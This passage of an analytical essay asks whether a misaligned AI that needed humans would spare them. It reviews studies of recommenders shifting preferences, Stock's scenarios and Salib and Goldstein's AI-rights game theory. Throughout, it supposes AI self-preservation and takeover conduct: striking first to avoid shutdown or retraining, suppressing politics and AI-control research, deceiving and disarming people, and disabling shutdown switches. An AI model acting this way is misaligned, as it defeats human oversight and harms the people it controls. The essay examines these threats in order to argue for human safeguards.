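If the model is roughly right, an AI that needed new culture would have reason to stop people from relying on it too much, and to keep groups apart so that its sources don't become too similar. It could discourage travel, translate badly on purpose or show each region different films. Separation might suit a small nation that wants to preserve its language, but not a young person who wants to leave.

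Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues give a related reason for variety in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, which studies AI systems that pool people's beliefs and report the result back to them. Local systems trained on nearby or specialised information improve learning in every environment the paper covers, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse about at least one thing. So an AI that wanted good information might run thousands of local systems, and people would hear many different voices even if one AI controlled them all.

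### Can software change what people want?

For selective cultivation to work, people have to take up the activities that the AI favours. Many would do so for money, but the AI might also try to change what they enjoy. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, films or products that a website shows each user, are an early example of software that can gain by changing people's tastes.

A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a program would learn to change what it was supposed to predict. In their simplest test, it had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around zero. It could make one vary less in the next round by guessing too high on the other. Programs did not learn to exploit this through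 ordinary training, but some did when the researchers trained several side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. On a simulated news site, the same method made users' interests change sooner, faster and further. The researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations would affect users' interests, so the result shows that training can exploit such an effect but doesn't measure how easily real people's interests change.

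Companies increasingly train recommenders to keep users engaged over long periods, which increases the software's incentive to change users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for example because a site has more videos about football than about falconry. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users towards the same narrow set of preferences. One that optimised only for immediate engagement did this too, but less strongly. The researchers reduced the effect by penalising the recommender when users' tastes differed from what they would have become with random recommendations. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful steering real recommenders do.

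There is now better evidence that real feeds can change people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among users who had started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. It did not detectably change which party people supported.

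Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who already had it. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. So a feed's influence can last even if people later gain the power to turn it off. But the effects were small, and the experiment did not test whether the algorithm gained anything by changing people's opinions. It may simply have shown them posts that held their attention.

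Recommendations do not always narrow people's tastes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption (2026)* reports an experiment on Netflix in which better recommendations moved viewers towards moderately popular titles. Older systems favour hits because they have plenty of data about them, while newer ones need much less data to predict who would like a less popular film. An AI that understood people well might likewise help them find unusual interests, which would be useful to it if it needed variety.

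But viewers can choose only from what Netflix offers, and Netflix also makes some of the films. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who discovers her tastes by trying things and a provider who decides what she can try. If the provider keeps offering similar combinations, she may never find out what she likes. In a culture that an AI had cultivated for generations, people might honestly report being content with the activities available to them, but this would be little evidence of what they would have chosen from a wider range.

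People can partly resist having their preferences steered. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who ignore some recommendations so that their preferences do not drift too far. This works best when people notice the steering and have alternatives. Ignoring an AI would be harder if it also paid their wages.

### What does the market for expert knowledge pay for?

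The market for expert training data already pays for the human activities that AI systems need. Mercor pays its contractors an average of about $133 a day each, although they can lose a project at short notice, as the writer Katya did.

Mercor turns away nearly all its applicants, so a contractor who asks for more money has reason to worry about being replaced, though many of those applicants may not be qualified. Contractors could gain leverage by collectively refusing to work, but they are scattered, and many may not know one another or which company will use their answers. A surgeon with a rare specialty is in a stronger bargaining position than a writer, at least until she has written down enough of what she knows.

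Katya could not make a living from writing, but she could earn money by explaining what good writing is. This resembles selective cultivation, although companies, not an AI, made the decisions. The market also does little to cultivate the skills it buys. Universities, newspapers and hospitals trained these experts, and a data company can hire them without paying for that training. An AI that expected to need experts for a century would have to fund schools and beginners' jobs to replace those who retire, much as Olson's stationary bandit pays for public goods, but it would need to do this only in the fields it used.

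### Would an AI know what to drop?

An optimist can reply that an AI would not know which human activities it would need later, so it should keep many of them. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to protect bank payments. An AI that had shut down every branch of mathematics that seemed useless in 1900 would have lost some very useful results.

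Suppose an activity takes 5 units of an AI's resources to support and has a 1% chance of yielding something worth 1,000 units. The expected yield is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so the AI gains 5 on average by supporting the activity, even though it will probably get nothing. If it supports 200 unrelated activities like this, it uses 1,000 units and can expect about two successes, worth 2,000. There is still about a 13% chance that all 200 fail, but a patient AI with many other resources could absorb that loss.

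This is a good argument, and it could protect much that looks useless, such as obscure languages, amateur astronomy and strange religions, even if the AI has no affection for them. But it works only if the expected yield exceeds the resources the AI spends. Here the break-even point is a 0.5% chance of success. At 0.4%, the expected yield is only 4 and the AI loses 1 by supporting the activity.

The AI might keep such an activity for a while to learn more about it, since a dead tradition is hard to revive. Suppose that one in four activities with an apparent chance of 0.4% really has a chance of 1.6%, and the other three have none. If the AI could test each one for 1, it would then support only the one in four with a real chance, at a gain of 16 − 5 = 11. The average gain per activity tested would be 11/4 − 1 = 1.75, so the trial would be worthwhile. But three-quarters of the activities would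 lose their support after the trial.

Better knowledge can also lead the AI to drop activities it would otherwise have supported. Suppose it supports a group of activities because they have, on average, a 1% chance of proving useful. It later learns that half of them have a 1.6% chance and the other half 0.4%, so it drops the half with the lower chance. Uncertainty therefore protects people less as the AI learns more about their activities, unless its needs keep changing in ways it cannot predict.

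Even when an AI is uncertain, it may gain more from a smaller version of an activity than from supporting it at its present size. If a much smaller version cost 1 and had a 0.8% chance of yielding the same 1,000, the AI would gain 7 on average, compared with 5 from the full version. It would therefore keep a language alive in a few villages and let the children of millions of other speakers grow up without it. Some activities that would not be worth supporting at full size could also survive in a small version. In both cases, most people would lose the chance to take part.

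Political self-government has a further disadvantage for the AI, because people who govern themselves might use their power to switch it off. Suppose that self-government also costs 5 and has a 1% chance of yielding 1,000, perhaps because free political argument produces ideas that the AI would not have had. Suppose, too, that there is a 0.1% chance that it leads people to remove the AI, which would cost it 100,000. The expected value is then

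10 − 5 − 0.001 × 100,000 = −95.

The AI would support self-government only if the chance that this led to its removal were below 0.005%, or one in 20,000. When the AI doesn't know what will happen, it has reason to wait and see with poetry but to be strict with politics, because one political mistake could harm it far more than any idea is likely to help it. It would have the same reason to be strict with trade unions, investigative journalism and research into how to control AI.

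The AI could still keep the parts of politics that gave it information and did not threaten it. People might debate freely, sign petitions and elect councils to look after parks, while the AI kept control of the power stations and the police. Even if people criticise honestly only when their criticism can change something, the AI could change a great deal in response to criticism it found useful without giving the critics any power. Imperial China had officials whose duties included criticising the emperor, and under the Ming dynasty some emperors listened to them and some ordered them beaten.

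## How much of the optimistic reading survives?

Optimists may expect that some people will survive, that most people will live tolerably, or that people will keep a real share of power. An AI that kept an old language alive in a few villages and let people petition it about parks would spare humanity, but most optimists hope for more than that.

Some people will survive as long as the premises of the dependence argument stay true. *Living with AGI*, which describes a small population of caretakers, claims little more than this. Most people will live tolerably only if the AI also needs most of them or loses almost nothing by sparing those it doesn't need, and has some reason not to keep them in misery. If people live by selling their work to AIs, their pay has to cover food and housing. People will keep a share of power only if they can refuse the AI something that it can't take by force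 or get elsewhere, and can still refuse after the AI has improved.

### Useful servants

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of people because they already do what it would want. He imagines a moderately capable AI deciding how to use them. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, install monitors everywhere, and mine rare earth minerals, which is too messy for robots. It would also get control of their weapons and deceive them into thinking that all this was their own idea and that the AI was serving them. Stock then observes that people are already doing these things and are cheap.

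This supports the hope that people would survive for as long as the work lasts, but not that they would keep power, because Stock's servants are deceived, watched and disarmed. And people build data centres today because companies expect to profit from them, which is poor evidence that an AI would still want human miners once robots could do the mining.

Stock also has an argument that doesn't depend on people being useful. Machines do badly in water and well in a cold vacuum, so he expects an AI to prefer space to Earth. If he is right, an AI could spare everyone and lose almost nothing, which would protect far more people than their work would. But the factories and power stations that could get an AI into space are all on Earth, so it might compete with people for land and electricity before it left.

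### What other species suggest

The online essay that compared people to bees also argues more broadly from natural history that powerful creatures with conflicting goals usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. People could perhaps wipe out jellyfish, but they find it easier to swim somewhere else, and almost everyone ignores plankton. The author expects a misaligned AI to treat people in one of these ways. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to kill people, but also to avoid them or work with them, so the author sees no reason why it would make catastrophe more likely.

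A small example shows that this last step is wrong. Suppose that wiping out a rival would use 100 units of resources and free land worth 50, while avoiding the rival would use 10. Avoidance is better, because it loses 10 instead of 50. If both options then need only a tenth of the resources, wiping out the rival uses 10 and still frees land worth 50, for a gain of 40, while avoidance loses 1. The stronger party now prefers to kill, even though its new ability reduced the resources needed for both options by the same proportion.

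The lesson of the historical record also depends on which cases one counts. Most species rarely meet people and don't compete with them for anything. Wolves in Britain did compete with people, because they ate sheep, and people killed all of them. The author admits that people have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning to, and that an AI might do the same to humanity.

Even if the argument worked, it would not support the hope that people will keep power. The author counts domestication as a form of mutual benefit and notes that Bengal cats no longer have to spend energy looking for food. An optimist could reasonably call that a tolerable life, but the cats have no say in how the household is run.

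### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are less confident that peace would come by itself. They think present law pushes people and misaligned AIs towards war. A company owns its AI and will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals are wrong. The AI can expect this, so it has a reason to strike first. They give the choice these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
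|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People do not attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000. A law against switching AIs off would not solve the problem, because people would gain by breaking it later and the AIs would know this.

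Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and go to court if it didn't receive the time. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep bargaining as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack. A side that expects to be attacked would still do better to attack, so peace also requires each side to trust the other not to. Salib and Goldstein hope that people could build this trust by granting the rights before AIs are dangerous.

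Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. But if an AI is impatient enough, no number of bargains will make trade worth more than a surprise attack, which is worth 5,000. With Thompson's discount factor δ, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000. Salib and Goldstein's figures are only illustrative, and larger bargains would make trade more attractive, but patience clearly matters more than they suggest.

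A bigger problem is the assumption that the winner of the war gets 5,000 and then nothing more, while the traders keep getting richer. An AI that had won would presumably go on producing things. If it could make 4 per round with the land and factories it had seized, it would never be worse off for giving up bargains worth 3. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make people safer in the long run only if human labour stayed valuable to AIs. In the shorter run, AIs might also trade for resources that people own, but that reason to trade would disappear once people had sold them.

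Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The findings are encouraging, but neither side in these conflicts could manufacture a replacement for the other.

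Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning what was left. Each side can therefore expect 40% from war and should prefer any peaceful split that gives it more. Suppose instead that the AI would win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 1%. The AI can then expect about 98% from war, and people about 1%. Both sides would still prefer a deal to war, but only one that gave people between about 1% and 2%. In a very rich world people might live well on that, though they would have little power.

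Among these optimists, Salib and Goldstein come closest to defending a real share of power for people. They want human law to govern AIs and think AIs could do without the vote. They compare AIs to foreign companies, which have property rights in most countries but no say in elections. But people can write the law for AIs only while they can enforce it, and they may be unable to enforce it even if AIs still need them.

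### Are people ever the most efficient choice?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the optimists on their If Anyone Builds It website that "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." An AI that needed people could keep them alive without keeping them happy, healthy or free, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare captive people with factory-farmed hens. Chess already illustrates their point about efficiency, since a person working with a strong chess program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors who use AI for diagnosis also often do worse than the AI would alone.

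Yudkowsky and Soares also object that optimists tend to start with an outcome people would like and then look for a reason an AI might want it. They would rather start with what the AI wants and ask how it could get the most of it with the least effort. Stock's argument is open to this criticism, since he explains why an AI might find servants useful but doesn't ask what else it could build with the same resources.

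Their reply is strong when the AI can specify exactly what it needs and check whether it has got it. In chess, for example, a good move is equally good whoever finds it. Machines can also multiply much faster than people. A reader of *What about the horses* estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting up another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. By those figures the human takes more than 500,000 times as long, so if an AI suddenly needed more of some kind of work, copies could do it long before any extra children grew up.

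But a better substitute might be possible and still not exist, or might take too much to build. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligence, which could probably design excellent robots, but an AI that had just seized power might have only a few unreliable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also can't show that every human input has a better source by pointing out that chess moves do. For example, an artificial mind could only guess what living people would decide.

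Even if AI could replace human workers, the computing power required may be too valuable to use that way. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that computing power will stay scarce compared with human labour. It calculates that engineers can increase chip density only about 140-fold, because transistor gates are now about 48 nanometres apart and a carbon atom is about 0.34 nanometres wide. That figure understates the possible gain because it compares lengths rather than areas, and an AI could also build more chips. But the article is right that demand may grow as computing gets cheaper, so there might never be any to spare.

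Salib and Goldstein explain why it matters which resource is scarce. They imagine an AI that is short of computing time and would rather use it to find prime numbers than to run the robots that maintain its computers. Like Thompson's AI, it might leave the less valuable work to people, who don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so if the AI were short of that instead, Salib and Goldstein say it would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

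Suppose a robot needs 1 hour of chip time and 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity to do a job. A person doing the same job needs no chip time but uses 10 kilowatt-hours, including the energy for food and housing.

| What is scarce | Value of an hour of chip time | Value of a kilowatt-hour | Resources used by the robot | Resources used by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 1 |
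| Energy | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The AI should hire the person if chips are scarce and use the robot if energy is scarce, even though the person works equally well in both cases. People's safety would then depend on which resource is scarce, and they may not control that. Salib and Goldstein are hopeful because a powerful AI might invent fusion power and then be short only of chips. But it might instead learn to make chips faster than it can build power stations, which would leave it short of energy.

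Even where an AI would gain from hiring people, it might gain more by killing them. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, so, as *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, it doesn't rule out gaining more by killing the other party and taking its property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that European settlers did not necessarily gain more from Native Americans' labour than from their land. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI would trade with people who already had some protection, but trade would not make unprotected people any safer.

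Trade may not feed people either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theory shows who should do which job, but not whether the pay will be enough. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib agreed that if far too many people could do the available work, competition could drive pay almost to zero "and everybody dies". He also agreed that explaining a job to a human worker might be too much trouble for an AI. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful, arguing that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise, and that they will control the wealth automation creates. People who owned that wealth could live well even if nobody needed their work, but only while they could stop an AI from taking it.

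Yudkowsky and Soares make two central points in the Chapter 5 resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One is about efficiency, and the other is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. They need both, because even slight concern could save people the AI had no use for.

Their reply therefore does the least damage to the hope that some people survive. One human input without a good substitute would be reason enough for an AI to keep a small population alive, and an AI that was unsure of its future needs could do the same as a precaution. The reply does much more damage to the other two hopes, which require the AI to gain from treating a great many people well or from letting them refuse.

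### Does being needed buy time?

An optimist can accept all this and still argue that dependence gives people more time. If an AI needs people for thirty years, they have that long to make it safe or build defences. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this period would last, but even Cotra's ten years would be worth having.

But if both sides know when the need will end, they may fight sooner. Suppose they know there will be ten more rounds of trade. In the tenth round, neither has any future trade to protect, so each may as well attack. Both can foresee this, so they have no future trade to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. On AXRP, Salib said that a date everyone could predict would have this effect, and that his proposal works only if both sides think trade might go on indefinitely. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that people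 should therefore avoid finding out how long they will be useful, or at least not tell the AI. Salib thought ignorance might be one option, but on balance he preferred to know more, because people could use the knowledge to shape what happens.

An AI that needed people might delay attacking them, since it would lose their work. People would have more reason to attack soon. Salib and Goldstein describe a "Thucydides Trap", in which a party that is strong now but expects to be weak later has an incentive to attack while it can. People would be in that position if they were becoming less useful and less powerful.

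Delay also gives the AI time to grow stronger. Salib and Goldstein admit that their own proposal could go wrong in this way. An AI with property rights might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become more powerful, and attack once it could win easily. Suppose people have a 50% chance of stopping an AI today and would have a 5% chance in twenty years. If survival afterwards is all that matters, waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 47% chance that people will use those years to make the AI safe. The twenty years would also be valuable in themselves, especially to people who are already old.

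Stock describes how badly people could waste the time. In his scenario, an AI that has grown tired of people waits a hundred years. Meanwhile, people move their transport, trade and homes onto systems it runs, and train robots to do everything people now do. They form friendships and love affairs with it. Then it switches itself off without warning. The power, water and food supplies fail, and 95% of people die within months. The survivors have no seeds and don't know how to farm. The AI then switches everything back on and hunts down whoever is left.

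Stock doesn't expect this to happen, and his 95% is part of the story, not an estimate. The plan is also weak because somebody might remove the AI's hardware while it was off. But the story shows how people could be useful to an AI for a century and still end up worse off, because by the end they depend on the AI and it no longer needs their work.

Time helps only if people can still withhold their work, organise and learn what is happening. For example, an AI might need workers in two countries for the next thirty years. In the first, engineers know which power stations the AI relies on, independent newspapers report when it builds replacements, and workers can call a strike. In the second, the AI controls the news and nobody else knows how the power system works. Workers in the first country can see that the AI will soon stop needing them and can act before then. Those in the second may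 find out only when the AI stops paying them, which is too late for a strike to achieve anything.

People would also have to ask for protections that last after the AI stops depending on them. A pay rise protects a worker only while the job lasts. Public control of power stations, or a right to inspect data centres, could still protect people afterwards if they managed to keep those powers. If they lost all such powers while the AI still depended on them, they would have little defence once that dependence ended.

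### Keeping people necessary, or able to refuse

Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to keep people necessary. The law could forbid AIs from getting better at certain jobs that people do best, and people could learn skills that complement those of AIs, perhaps with brain implants. They acknowledge that such a law would also reduce what people could gain from AIs. If people can enforce the ban, they already have power over the AI that doesn't come from being needed, and if they can't, the AI can learn the forbidden jobs anyway. Even if the ban worked, it would keep people useful, which can give a ruler a reason to force them to work as well as a reason to pay them.

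Other proposals would help people to refuse. Salib and Goldstein discuss a global system for shutting down a dangerous AI, which critics have called infeasible. They argue that even an unreliable switch could deter an attack. In the earlier example with a δ of 0.999, the AI could expect 3,000 from trade and 5,000 from a surprise attack. If people had a switch that would defeat the attack with probability *p*, the attack would be worth 5,000 × (1 − *p*), so trade would be better for the AI if *p* was above 40%.

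People could also threaten to destroy something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might hurt an AI badly but hinder people only modestly, since they do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. The system would be dangerous if it went off by accident, and an AI would have a strong reason to disable it first. For example, a system with a 40% chance of working today might have a 4% chance after the AI had spent a year looking for faults.

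The threat would also have to be conditional, because an AI that expected people to switch it off whatever it did would gain nothing by behaving well. This is the best argument for combining a switch with legal rights, since an AI with property and contracts would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would punish AIs for secretly gaining power, even if the AIs had not yet hurt anyone, and would base the penalty on how much an AI had gained from the violation.

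Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes that people refuse earlier, by not building uncontrollable general AI or superintelligence, while still developing many kinds of AI as tools. This would spare people from having to bargain with something stronger than themselves, but it would require companies and governments to hold back even when a rival might not.

The proposals support different hopes:

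| Proposal | Some people survive | Most people live tolerably | People keep a share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve some jobs for people | Yes, while the ban holds | Only if enough people share in the pay | Not unless they can also refuse to work |
| Give AIs contract and property rights | Yes, while trade is worth more than war | Possibly, if people earn enough or own enough | Only while people can enforce the law |
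| Keep a shutdown system or a threat to chip production | Yes, if it deters the AI | Not by itself | Yes, if people share control of it |
| Do not build uncontrollable AI | Yes, as far as that danger goes | Depends on how people govern themselves | Possible, but depends on who controls the tools |

The condition about shared control matters because a few people could have the power to refuse an AI while most people have no say. If five executives controlled the only shutdown system, the AI would have a reason to satisfy those five. They might use their position to protect everyone else, or they might trade it for their own wealth and safety. The rest of humanity would have a share of power only if the system were under the authority of courts and elected governments that neither the executives nor the AI could overrule.
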